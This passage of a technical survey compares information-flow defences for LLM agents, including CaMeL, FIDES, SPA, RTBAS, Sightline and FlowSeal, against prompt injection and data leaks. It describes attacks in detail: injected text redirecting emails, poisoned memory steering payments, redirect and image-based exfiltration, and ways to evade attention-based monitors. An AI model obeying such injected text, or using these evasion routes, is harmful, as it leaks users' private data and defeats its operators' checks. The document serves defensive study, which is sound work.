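By the paper's classification, about 26 of the 97 tasks only require passing data along, 51 also need the quarantined model, and 20 are data dependent. A planner that finished every task in the first two groups and none in the third would average about 75% over the four settings. FIDES with o1 fell about 14 points short of that. Many of the data-dependent tasks are in banking, where the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to block.

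In the travel setting, though, FIDES completed fewer tasks than the basic planner with checks, 41% against 73% with GPT-4o and 68% against 75% with o1. Many of the travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaves, so the checks hardly reduced the basic planner's completion rate, and it didn't have to handle variables as FIDES does.

The test is better evidence about injections than about confidentiality. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers added them. They marked a field as untrusted if any injection task used it, so the integrity labels matched the benchmark's attacks exactly. An operator wouldn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. For the confidentiality labels, they worked out the permitted readers from the task definitions. The program checked these labels when data went out but hid data in variables only because of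 integrity labels, so the completion rates don't show how well hiding works for a case like Bob's salary email. The tested planner also lacked constrained decoding, because few of the tasks needed it.

The email policy in the test was also looser than the one in Alice's example. It allowed a message to someone outside the readers set if the planner had chosen the call in a trusted context, on the assumption that the user intended it. Under that policy, task 4 would leak the salaries to Carol, because Alice's request is trusted. The program would also send them if the planner had picked Carol by mistake.

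### CaMeL and plans written as code

The FIDES planner chooses one call at a time, whereas CaMeL's planner writes a whole program first. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL works and why the Dual LLM pattern was not enough.

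For example, a user might ask an agent to send Bob a document when Bob's address and the document's name are both in a file of meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps and calls the quarantined model to extract the address. An instruction hidden in the notes makes the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead. The plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker.

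In CaMeL, the planner sees only the user's request and expresses its plan in a restricted version of Python. A plan for Alice's task 5 might look like this:

```
mail  = read_mail(sender="Bob")
reply = ask_quarantined_model("Draft a reply", mail)
send_mail(to="Bob", body=reply)
news  = read_mail(sender="Newsletter")
send_mail(to="Dan", body=news)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It can determine that `reply` depends on `mail` and that `news` doesn't, which was impossible from the mixed context of the tracked loop. It attaches metadata called capabilities to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), these record the value's sources and who may read it. Before each call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that takes the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call and gives a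 reason.

A policy could require a trusted recipient address for Bob's document. The address came from notes that others can edit, so the interpreter would block the message or ask the user to approve it. *The LLMbda Calculus* models a similar plan in its formal language. The address that the quarantined model extracts from an email tests as untrusted, while the subject and body that the planner wrote test as trusted.

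The design also reduces what the planning model's provider learns, because its servers receive the user's request but not the contents of the user's mail. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a smaller model on the user's own computer could do it.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later tests by other groups support this for attacks, but not for ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. *Kairos* tested it with two different models. Averaged over the four settings, 0.2% and 0.4% of attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 38.0% and 40.4% of tasks without an attack. Both groups were comparing CaMeL with their own rival systems, and the results depend on the policies and adapters they used,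 but CaMeL left most ordinary tasks unfinished in both evaluations.

Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. They warn that users who face too many approval requests may start approving all of them.

The interpreter detects a forbidden call only on reaching it, after earlier steps have already run. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that searches all possible paths, to look for a violation. For example, it can reject a plan that would send a message to an address from the quarantined model. It then gives the planner a description of the violating path so that the planner can repair the plan. Checks that depend on actual values or sets of allowed readers still have to wait until the plan runs.

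### SPA's check on branches and loops

SPA (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) also checks the whole plan first, but rejects an unsafe plan instead of asking for a repair. Each step in a plan retrieves a stored result, calls a tool, queries the quarantined model, shows something to the user, chooses between branches, or repeats steps for each item in a collection.

The checker goes through the plan in order and keeps a control label, written pc, for the decisions that led to the current step. A step that uses the values x₁ to xₙ gets the label:

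λ(step) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

At a branch, the checker joins pc with the condition's label and applies the result to both alternatives, because either could run. In a loop, it joins pc with the collection's label.

A loop can leak data in the same way as the earlier plan, which forwarded the newsletter only if Bob's email reported pay rises. If a plan sends the newsletter to everyone Bob's email lists for a pay rise, pc becomes {Alice, Bob} inside the loop, and the plan fails the check if Carol could be a recipient. A method that tracked only the text of each message would miss this leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* also concludes that CaMeL-style tags are not enough for every plan if they follow data but ignore control flow.

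Checking in advance works less well for mixed data, because the checker can't use the individual labels of emails that haven't arrived yet. SPA instead gives each tool a fixed baseline label for its output and a fixed limit on the data it may receive. With a single `read_mail` tool, the newsletter would get the same label as Bob's email, and SPA would reject task 5 unless the operator provided a separate tool for newsletters. The limit on `send_mail` doesn't depend on the recipient either, so SPA couldn't distinguish task 3 from task 4 without splitting that tool as well. SPA tracks data precisely within a plan, but it labels tool outputs and limits tool inputs in the same way as a fixed tool classification.

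In the AgentDojo test, label checks reduced the share of tasks SPA completed from 53.0% to 29.0% by stopping many runs before execution. The share of runs that reached execution fell from about 81% to about 37%, and the checker rejected about 53%. The planning model was GPT-5.4-nano, a small model whose limits partly explain the 53.0% completion rate without the checks.

The checker's rules are less strict for the user display than for other sinks. If a plan would show the user something the display policy forbids, SPA replaces that item with a redaction mark and delivers the rest.

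### Labels in the agent's memory

An agent that remembers earlier work can bring hidden data back into its context. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and keep its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed, and the agent sends the money to the attacker. The plan is correct on both days, and the invoice needn't contain any instruction to the model.

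SPA stores each result as a value, a label and a description that the planner may see. The description gives the result's format, what it represents, why an earlier plan produced it and which request it came from. The planner writes the explanatory parts of the description before any tool runs, so an attacker's text can't get into them. A later plan can retrieve the value by reference, and the value keeps its original label.

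To test this, Girrens and Wang turned the 97 AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests depend on earlier results. SPA completed 62.5% of the conversations without label checks and 35.3% with them. With the checks on, later plans retrieved the result they needed 89.9% of the time when an earlier request had stored it, and 73.4% of the time when cases with nothing stored are included. The planner could therefore usually find the right item from its description, without seeing its contents.

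With the checks on, the attack success rate was 0.2%, including two travel runs that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan. The test is weak evidence about attacks through memory because Girrens and Wang used AgentDojo's existing attack, which mostly targets the results of the current request. Its injected text was not designed to wait for a later request. Even when they removed the label checks and let the planner read stored values directly, the attack success rate was only 0.6%.

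### A subagent that can still use tools

A quarantined model can't call tools, so it can't look up a missing detail while it reads. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) lets a second agent look up such details under label checks. Its system, ELBA, requires agents to write programs in Haskell, where a program's type shows what effects it may have, such as writing to a file. Before a program runs, a typechecker rejects it if it could have forbidden effects. An existing Haskell library tracks and checks the labels during the run.

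The main agent can give a task to a subagent whose label rises as it reads data. The subagent returns its result as a labelled value that the main agent can pass to a tool without reading it, much like a FIDES variable. The subagent can call tools too, but the library blocks any call that the subagent's current label doesn't permit.

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. The table gives the range over the four models when there was no attack:

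| System | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| ELBA | 14 to 18 tasks | 8 to 10 tasks |
| CaMeL | 13 to 17 tasks | 4 to 6 tasks |

The two systems did about equally well with the policies off, so most of CaMeL's loss in this test came from its policy checks, not from the separation between the two models. Newer models didn't remove that loss. With the policies on, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL, but the sample was only 21 tasks, and for one model the 95% confidence interval for ELBA's advantage ran from -7.4 to +34.1 percentage points. The advantage was clearer in tests with attacks, which had 105 runs for each model and attack. The systems also used different policies, so the result doesn't compare their planners alone.

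None of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against any of the four models in either system, even with the policies off. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case in which any ELBA subagent that read an injection followed it. With the policies off, 15.5% to 42.2% of these injections succeeded, depending on the model. Turning the policies on stopped all of them but lowered the share of tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%. ELBA also took about three times as long as CaMeL on AgentDojo, mainly because its agents query a model again as they read new data, while CaMeL writes its program once.

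## Estimating which inputs influenced an output

Variables no longer help once the planner has read the text of Bob's email. The join then gives the email's label to everything the planner writes, even text that doesn't depend on the email. In task 5, the newsletter that Alice's assistant forwards to Dan would be the same if Bob had never written. A second remedy for label creep is to estimate which inputs an output depends on and keep only their labels. The estimates are sometimes wrong, and the consequences of an error depend on what the program does with the original output.

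### Regenerating from a smaller context

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for a less restricted set of inputs that would have led to much the same output. Their method, which a journal published in 2025, works like this:

1. The program runs the model on the full context C and gets an output y. The join of all the labels in C is L.
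2. The program tries a more permissive label L′. It keeps only the documents that L′ covers, C|L′ = {c ∈ C : ℓ(c) ⊑ L′}.
3. It measures how well the model would have predicted y from this smaller context. It accepts L′ if U(y | C) − U(y | C|L′) ≤ λ, where U is a score and λ is a tolerance that the operator sets.
4. It repeats this with still more permissive labels until none passes.
5. It runs the model again on the smaller context, discards y, and returns the new output y′ with the label L′.

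The score U is the negative of perplexity, which is 1 divided by the (geometric) average probability that the model gives each token of y. Suppose this average is 0.90 for the newsletter with everything in context, and 0.88 without Bob's email. Perplexity rises from 1.11 to 1.14, which is within the tolerance of 0.2 used in the agent experiment, so the program accepts the smaller context. The message to Dan is then public, and task 5 can finish. For a summary that quotes salaries, removing Bob's email might lower the average from 0.90 to 0.30. Perplexity would rise to 3.33, and the program would keep the stricter label.

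The last step makes the label safe even when the estimate is wrong. Suppose the tolerance is too loose in task 4, and the program treats the summary for Carol as independent of Bob's email. The model then writes a new summary from the product plan alone. This summary answers Alice's request less well, but it doesn't contain the salaries. Carol would have received them if the program had only relabelled the original summary. The new summary is also safe if an injected instruction causes the wrong estimate, because the program controls the model's input on the second run.

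This guarantee covers the text of the new output, but not the choice of label. The program chooses L′ after examining the whole context, including secrets. If the contents of Bob's email affect whether the program can loosen the label, Dan may learn something about the email from whether a message arrives. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover this kind of leak either.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with two Llama-2 models, which date from 2023:

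| Test | What counts as success | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 questions, each with 14 separately labelled documents | Finding exactly the right set of labels | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 647 questions about news articles | Finding the looser label | 56.7% | 39.3% |
| 20 agent conversations | Finding the looser label | 85% | 95% |
| The same 20 conversations, asking the model which documents it used | Finding the looser label | 45% | 80% |

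The news and agent tests include only cases where a looser label was possible, and their labels were about integrity. In the agent test, when the looser label was correct, the regenerated answers matched the reference answers about as well as the originals did. On the news questions, 22.7% of the labels that the 7B model loosened left out a source the answer needed. Twenty conversations is a small sample, and each retrieval returned at most two documents, far fewer than an office assistant would read.

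The method also adds model calls. With two labels, such as public and secret, the program needs to test only one smaller context. Using lists of permitted readers as labels makes the search harder because often neither of two lists contains the other. In the first test, 14 documents with separate labels gave 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations. An operator can skip the search if the destination is known in advance. For a message to Dan, the program can remove everything Dan may not read and have the model write the message from what remains.

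An attacker can't make the new output carry too loose a label, but can make the method less useful. Siddiqui and colleagues note that distracting text from an unreliable source could prevent the program from ever finding a looser label. The agent would then have to use the conservative join, and the user's messages would be blocked as before.

### Screening the context before each call

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, February 2025) replaces the search over labels with a single estimate before each tool call. The system divides the context into labelled regions, such as the body of one email. A screener picks the regions that the next step seems to need, and the system joins their labels into one. It then masks every region whose label is not at or below the joined label, and the model writes the tool call from what is left.

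Two screeners estimate which regions of the context influence the agent's output. The first is a second language model acting as a judge. The program puts numbered markers around the regions, and the judge lists the ones that matter. The second screener uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier piece of text as it writes. The agent first drafts a message. A small open model then processes the context and the draft, and a trained classifier uses that model's attention scores to decide which regions the draft depended on. The program discards the draft and has the agent write the real message from the masked context. The classifier was right 81% of the time on test data.

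As in the previous method, a screener's mistake can't put masked text into the output. If the screener omits a region that the task needs, the model may fail at the task. If it includes an irrelevant region, the label becomes too strict.

The program asks the user only when the label violates the policy of the tool the agent wants to call. In task 5, a good screener would leave out Bob's email, and the newsletter would go to Dan without confirmation. In task 4, the summary needs the email, so the program would ask Alice before sending the summary to Carol. Zhong and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's custom GPTs, which at the time required confirmation of every tool call.

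On AgentDojo's 629 attack cases, with GPT-4o as the agent, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Completion of the user's tasks during attacks fell by less than 1% with the judge and about 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks, it fell by 10% with the judge and 7.4% with the screener. Completion fell most on the Slack tasks, to 22% with the judge and 33% with the screener, because many of them involve reading an untrusted website and acting on its contents.

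The test had no user to answer questions, so the program skipped every call it would have asked about. A real user could have allowed some of the affected tasks to succeed, but could also have approved an attack. One injection got around the policy because it was in text labelled as trusted. The perfect score is also weak evidence of how accurate the screeners are, because the masking and the skipped calls would have stopped most attacks even with a poor screener.

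A separate test of 37 tasks in shopping, payments and flight booking is more informative about accuracy. It measured how often each method asked for no good reason, and how often it failed to ask when the task really did need private data:

| Method | Asked needlessly | Failed to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | 29.7% | 0% |
| Mask all private data and never ask | 0% | 51.4% |
| RTBAS with the judge | 8.1% | 10.8% |
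| RTBAS with attention | 16.2% | 10.8% |

If the program fails to ask the user, it goes ahead with the private data masked. This doesn't leak the data, but the program might try to book a flight without the card number. When the user refused every request, RTBAS completed 40% of the tasks with the judge and 43% with attention. A system that asked about every call completed none of the tasks in the worst case and 91% when the user approved everything.

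Screening roughly doubled the agent's running time on AgentDojo's banking tasks, from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 with attention and 9.7 with the judge. The cost of the model calls roughly doubled too.

### Auditing flows after the run

Some programs check a finished output instead of writing a second one. The checker in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* is a separate model call that receives only the relevant sensitive records and the text the agent proposes to send. If the checker fails to detect a paraphrased salary, the salary stays in the text, because masking hasn't removed it.

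NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, makes its judgement later still. It analyses an agent's logs after the run, so it can find a leak but not prevent one. For each call to a sink, it works out which earlier sources could have reached that call, including sources that the agent saved to memory in a previous session. It then looks for signs of the source in the call's arguments, starting with the cheapest test:

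- It looks for a unique marker that it planted in the source.
- It looks for copied fragments.
- It compares the meaning of the two texts, using numerical representations called embeddings.
- It compares the call with small chunks of the source, in case one relevant paragraph sits in a long page.

If all of these fail, NeuroTaint tests for implicit propagation. It replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint counts the source as an influence, even if it is not a good reason for the call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* points out that a false memory can cause an action even though it supports nothing.

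The researchers tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark they built with 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half the scenarios contain a flow from a source to a sink. For comparison, they ran a baseline that they call FIDES, after the planner by Costa and colleagues:

| Kind of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flows found** | | | |
| Wording reused closely | 30 | 30 | 29 |
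| Text paraphrased over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Data carried across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Implicit control flow | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| All scenarios with a flow | 200 | 187 | 108 |
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Source and sink both used, but no flow | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Similar topic, but no flow | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| All scenarios without a flow | 200 | 16 | 106 |

The baseline received the benchmark's list of sources and sinks, and treated a known path from a source to a sink as evidence of a flow. Unlike the FIDES planner described earlier, it didn't hide data in variables. It also didn't behave like a conservative join, which would have caught the implicit flows within a session, and those across sessions if the labels stayed with the stored data. The baseline found 17 of the 40 implicit flows. In four of the 20 frameworks it raised no alarm, although half the scenarios there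 contained a flow.

Its misses are therefore not evidence that the join misses flows. The 94 false alarms are closer to what an operator should expect from the join. The join would probably have raised more, because the source and the sink both appear in all 140 of those scenarios.

NeuroTaint may raise more false alarms in practice than its reported figure suggests. It flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output merely shared a topic with the source, and documents in a real office often share topics. The evaluation also used a stricter similarity threshold for "safe-control" policies, 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60. If those policies correspond to the harmless scenarios, an operator couldn't copy the setting, because nobody knows in advance which runs are harmless.

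The main results come from an agent on GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the share of flows found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. The researchers suggest that the stronger model blocked some attacks before any data reached a sink. TaintBench labels each scenario by what is supposed to happen in it, so a blocked attack still counts as a missed flow.

### A calibrated error rate

None of these estimates limits how often it misses a flow. Sightline, a method introduced in November (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), adds such a limit. After a model call finishes, it scores how likely each input is to have influenced the output and removes the labels of inputs that score below a threshold.

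Sightline computes the score from the model's attention weights, which set how much each input contributes at each attention head (one of the model's many units that compute their own weights). A simple statistical model, trained on calls whose true flows are known, combines the readings from every head. Xu and colleagues gave computer-checked proofs that small changes to an input can affect a transformer's output only through attention to that input. They also proved that an input can receive heavy attention without being used, or faint attention and still be used, so the readings alone can't certify that a label is safe to drop.

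DAPLab's *GIF* (2026) measures how strongly a stretch of input influences the output, but it can miss that influence when the model is confident. Xu and colleagues show that this kind of signal shrinks with 1 − p, where p is the probability of the model's preferred token. If Bob's email makes the model 99.9% sure of answering "yes", the signal almost disappears, even though the email decided the answer. On the 20% of outputs where models were most confident, GIF ranked a true flow above a non-flow 62.5% to 75.3% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 90.9% to 96.0% for Sightline and 50% for guessing.

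Removing one input at a time fails when the same content appears twice. If the salaries are in both Bob's email and a meeting note, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither appears to have influenced it. NeuroTaint's placeholder test also replaces one source at a time, so it could make this mistake. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid it by removing all documents above the chosen label at once.

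Sightline sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any score into one with a known error rate. For agents, the researchers grouped calls into episodes. They drew one true flow at random from each of n episodes, sorted the flows by score, and used this rule:

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, and the threshold is the k-th lowest score

Here α is the miss rate the operator will accept. With 199 episodes and α = 5%, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If a new episode is no different in kind from those 199, the score of a flow from it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 200. The chance that the score falls below the threshold, so that Sightline drops the flow's label by mistake, is at most 10/200 = 5%.

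Xu and colleagues tested this on an AgentDojo agent under attack, running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They analysed 120 tool-calling turns from 106 episodes, with α at 5%. Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep (labels that the join had attached from inputs that didn't reach the output), with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. The next-best method removed 38.3%, and the other six removed at most 15.7%.

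Removing half the unneeded labels may remove fewer than half the needless blocks. If two irrelevant emails would each block a message and Sightline clears only one, the program still blocks the message.

A simulated integrity policy stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack. With a sample that small, the true share of such calls that get through could still plausibly be as high as about 8%. Sightline also runs quickly, taking 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call in the researchers' timing tests. If the agent uses a closed model, an open model can read the same text instead.

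### What calibration promises

The guarantee holds on average over episodes and calibration data, for one true flow drawn at random from each episode. An episode with several sensitive flows has several chances of a miss, so the share of episodes with at least one miss can exceed the calibrated rate.

The miss rate can also be higher than average for some kinds of output. In a separate analysis of ordinary program calls, Sightline was calibrated to miss 5% of flows but missed 10.1% in the most confident fifth. An operator can reduce this problem by calibrating each group separately.

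The guarantee also requires new episodes to be exchangeable with the calibration episodes, meaning that if the two sets were shuffled together, nothing in their statistics would tell them apart. Moving an agent to a different department might break this assumption. An attacker can also break it deliberately, by trying many phrasings until one makes the model use a secret while the secret's score stays low. Sightline might then miss the flow every time the attacker reuses that phrasing. The 5% limit doesn't apply to those episodes, because the attacker didn't draw them at random.

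Xu and colleagues prove that an attention head can give almost no weight to an input even when changing that input would flip the output. None of the 11,746 true flows they recorded for Qwen3-8B had attention this low, but neither those inputs nor the AgentDojo attacks were designed to evade Sightline.

Even without an attacker, a small miss rate adds up. Suppose a method misses a sensitive flow in 4% of episodes, and an agent runs 1,000 episodes that each contain one. If every episode has the same 4% chance:

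expected misses = 1,000 × 0.04 = 40

If the episodes are also independent, the total number of misses will usually be between about 28 and 52. The chance of at least one miss in m episodes is 1 − 0.96ᵐ, which passes one half after 17 episodes and reaches about 87% after 50. Over all 1,000 episodes, at least one miss is practically certain.

A miss leaks data immediately only if the message goes to someone outside the readers set. If the method drops the label on Bob's salaries but the message goes to Bob, nothing leaks at that point. If one in ten missed flows went to someone outside the set, the 40 misses would produce about four leaks. A dropped label can also cause a leak later, because an agent may save the mislabelled text to a file and read it again in another session.

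If the labels are correct, the conservative join would miss none of the 1,000 flows, and no attacker can change that by rewording an email. But it also keeps the label of every irrelevant input, so it retains all the label creep, half of which Sightline removed.

Dropping labels from finished text therefore reduces needless blocks, but it leaves the operator with a statistical guarantee at best, and with none if an attacker can choose the inputs. That may be acceptable for an agent that handles routine internal documents, where a few misses in a hundred would do little damage. It is too risky for payroll data in an agent that reads mail from strangers. For that agent, the operator could use Sightline's scores to decide what to mask and then have the model rewrite the message. If the scores missed a flow, Alice's summary would usually lack a detail, but the salaries would stay out of it.

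## Checking labels when data leaves

A label prevents a leak only if a program compares it with the data's destination and refuses the call when the two don't match. The program makes this comparison, called the release check, just before it runs a tool that sends data out. It uses the label to determine who may read the data, and the tool and its arguments to determine who will be able to see it.

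### Two release policies

Costa and colleagues set out two basic policies. Under the confidentiality policy, everyone who can see the destination must be an allowed reader. If D is the set of people who can see the destination and R(a) is the readers set of an argument a, the call may go ahead if:

D ⊆ R(a), for every argument a that the tool sends out

The salary summary, whose readers set is {Alice, Bob}, can't go to Bob with a copy to Carol, because D is then {Bob, Carol}.

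The other policy covers consequential actions, such as paying a bill or deleting a file, and requires them to rest on trusted data. If λ is an integrity label, the rule is:

λ(choice of tool) ⊔ λ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(aₙ) = T

A single untrusted argument makes the combined label untrusted and blocks the call. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues applied this rule only to the choice of tool, so that the planner could still send a message whose body came from a stranger's email.

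An operator can require both policies, or accept any call that satisfies either one. With the integrity rule in its relaxed form, the results for Alice's assistant would be:

| What happens | Trusted choice? | Allowed reader? | Both required | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice asks the assistant to send Carol the plan summary | Yes | Yes | Sent | Sent |
| Alice asks for the salary summary to go to Bob, but the model addresses it to Carol | Yes | No | Blocked | Sent |
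| A stranger's email gets the model to forward the newsletter to Dan | No | Yes | Blocked | Sent |
| A stranger's email gets the model to send Dan the salaries | No | No | Blocked | Blocked |

Costa and colleagues used the looser "either" option for email in their tests. It allows data to go to someone outside the readers set only if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision to send it, a property known as robust declassification.

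This stops attackers but not the agent's own mistakes, as the second row shows. It also wouldn't stop Alex's assistant from sending Marco the sales figures if Priya and Marco were both trusted colleagues.

Requiring both policies stops these mistakes, but it also blocks harmless messages once a stranger's email is in the planner's context. If the operator cares only about leaks, the confidentiality policy alone gives the right result in all four cases. The integrity policy is meant to prevent other harms, such as an attacker using Alice's account to send spam or make payments.

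### Sinks still need a fixed classification

The label and the recipient can change with every call, but the program can't determine from them which policy applies. Somebody has to decide in advance whether each tool is a sink, which argument specifies the destination, and which arguments carry data.

For their tests, Costa and colleagues assigned policies to 27 tools by hand. Five tools, including those for sending email and posting to a channel, could run if the call satisfied either policy. Adding people to a calendar event required both. The other 21, including `share_file` and `post_webpage`, required only a trusted choice of tool. In a trusted context, the program would therefore have let the agent share any file with anyone, even if the file was labeled accurately.

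FlowSeal, the defence in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, sorts tools into lists of functions that read, write or share, and checks outgoing data only for those that write or share. If an operator listed `fetch_web` as a reading function, the product plan in task 6 would go out inside the web address without FlowSeal comparing any labels. A tool missing from all the lists also runs without a check, so omitting a tool can matter as much as misclassifying it.

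### Destinations that are easy to misjudge

For a web request, D includes whoever runs the server, because the address can carry data. The server can also redirect the request elsewhere after the check. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested a program that followed redirects automatically. One redirect delivered 21 bytes of a protected item to an attacker's server, although the program had approved only the original destination. Nothing reached the attacker when the program returned the redirect to the tool instead of following it.

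Links and images can leak data even if every recipient is allowed to read the message. As with the invisible image in the ChatGPT application for Mac, displaying a message can send an image's address, along with any data in it, to an outside server. The confidentiality check in Costa and colleagues' tests therefore also rejects any message containing an untrusted link. This would also block messages with harmless links, such as those in most newsletters, because the program would have to treat them as untrusted.

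For a group chat, D contains every participant, including those who never post. A mailing list has a single address for all its members, so the program has to look them up. *APPA* lets an operator register a trusted lookup for this. The membership can also grow after the check. The operator should therefore also treat a tool that adds people to a channel as a sink, because it may give them access to everything already posted there, even though it sends no text itself.

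The reply to the user is easy to overlook because it isn't a tool call. Costa and colleagues leave it unchecked by default. That is reasonable if Alice is the only person who sees the reply and she is allowed to read everything the assistant can reach, but not if the agent answers customers or posts in a shared channel. They note that the program can also apply its policies to every action, including the final reply. *APPA* treats the reply as a sink with its own recipients.

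### Tools that read and send in one call

Suppose Alice adds a tool called `email_file`, which opens a file and emails it in a single call. She has just started a session, so the context is public. The model calls the tool to send the product plan to Dan.

In the tracked loop described earlier, the program checks the call before it adds the label of any stored data the tool reads. The only arguments are a file name and Dan's address, both public, so the check passes. The program labels the result correctly, but only after Dan has received the plan.

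*APPA* avoids this by checking the label that the context will have after the call. If C is the current context label and ℓ is the declared label of what the tool reads, the condition is:

D ⊆ R(C ⊔ ℓ) = R(C) ∩ R(ℓ)

When the declared label is {Alice, Bob, Carol}, Dan is not an allowed reader, so the program blocks the call before the tool opens the file. The paper proves that such a tool can leak data if the program checks only the earlier label. Its example is a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company in one call.

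The declared label is a fixed tool label, so it is the same for every file in the folder. If the folder also holds a public brochure, the program will also stop `email_file` from sending that to Dan. Splitting the tool into one that reads the file and one that sends it would let the program use the actual file's label.

*APPA* checks a second time when the tool returns, comparing the actual result with policy before the model can see it. This can keep unexpected data out of the context, but if the tool's declaration was wrong, the check can't recall an email the tool has already sent.

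### Where the check must sit

The check has to run in code outside the model, at a point that every tool call passes through. If it is only an instruction in the prompt, the model applies it after reading text that may have been written to mislead it. The service that receives the call can't replace this check, because it checks what the user's credentials permit, not what the task requires. A gateway for tool calls doesn't cover traffic that bypasses it, so an agent that can run shell commands, for example, also needs network checks.

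*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes such a boundary, built at the data company Redpanda. The boundary inspects each call before it reaches the service and each response before it reaches the model. It gets the agent's identity from the platform, so an agent can't choose a more lenient policy by giving another name. Hiding a forbidden tool from the agent's list isn't enough, because the agent may still be able to call it.

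The experiment compared agents given only prompted instructions with agents that also had the boundary, using four models and simulated versions of the office systems Jira and ServiceNow. A run failed if protected data entered the model's context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden action went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% with instructions alone to 0.2% with the boundary. Part of that drop follows from the definition of failure, since a prompt can't stop a tool from returning a protected field. The share of requests fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, although more of the completed work was both useful and safe.

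This boundary relies on rules for particular operations, records and fields instead of labels that follow data, and it doesn't check the agent's final answer. In four answers, the agent gave an exact protected value that it had reconstructed without the value ever entering the model's context. In another trial, an agent learned something from the number of rows left after filtering. A release check that compares labels can also miss such inferences, because the numbers the agent reasons from may all be public.

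### When the model judges the request

In September 2026, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* reported on attacks against agents in which the model itself decides whether a request is a privacy risk. The attacker is an outsider who talks to someone's assistant to get private records that the assistant can read. The attacks contain no injected commands. One presents the disclosure as ordinary collaborative work, one gets the agent to reveal facts through what it leaves unchanged, and one makes the request in one channel and gets the disclosure in another.

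The researchers ran each attack three times in 105 simulated scenarios, with an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2, a late-2025 model. The first three defences in the table are prompts that an earlier project strengthened by repeatedly attacking and revising them. The fourth is a prompt about privacy norms, and the fifth is a model that filters the agent's output.

| Defence | Items leaked: collaboration | Items leaked: omission | Items leaked: two channels | Harmless tasks completed |
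|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent instructions | 31.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% | 75.9% |
| Consent and identity steps | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| The same, after another round of revision | 51.8% | 69.7% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| Privacy-norms prompt | 89.9% | 67.7% | 43.8% | 56.8% |
| Output filter | 62.2% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 25.1% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.4% |

The model had leaked only 1.9% to 3.0% of items under the earlier project's attacks when its prompt included consent and identity steps. The model starts these steps when it receives a request for information, so it skips them if it mistakes the request for something else.

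FlowSeal puts the decision to check in code. When the agent calls a tool that writes or shares, the program:

1. extracts the destination and the content from the call's arguments;
2. allows the call if the destination is on a trusted list, and blocks it if the destination is on an untrusted list;
3. for any other destination, collects the protected records that the recipient isn't cleared to see;
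4. allows the call if there are none, and otherwise asks a separate model whether the content reveals anything from those records.

The separate model does not receive the conversation, so the adversary's framing can reach it only through the outgoing content. It outputs one word, "safe" or "blocked".

FlowSeal relies on the separate model to decide whether to allow nearly every message to an unknown recipient, because it counts every protected record as potentially used from the start. Its enforcement is therefore not fully deterministic. When the researchers replaced the model with a rule that always blocked, the collaboration attack leaked 1.3% of items, but the agent completed no harmless tasks. With a rule that always allowed, the attack leaked 24.9%. Because of this reliance on the model, the paper's confidentiality proof excludes cases in which the model wrongly outputs "safe".

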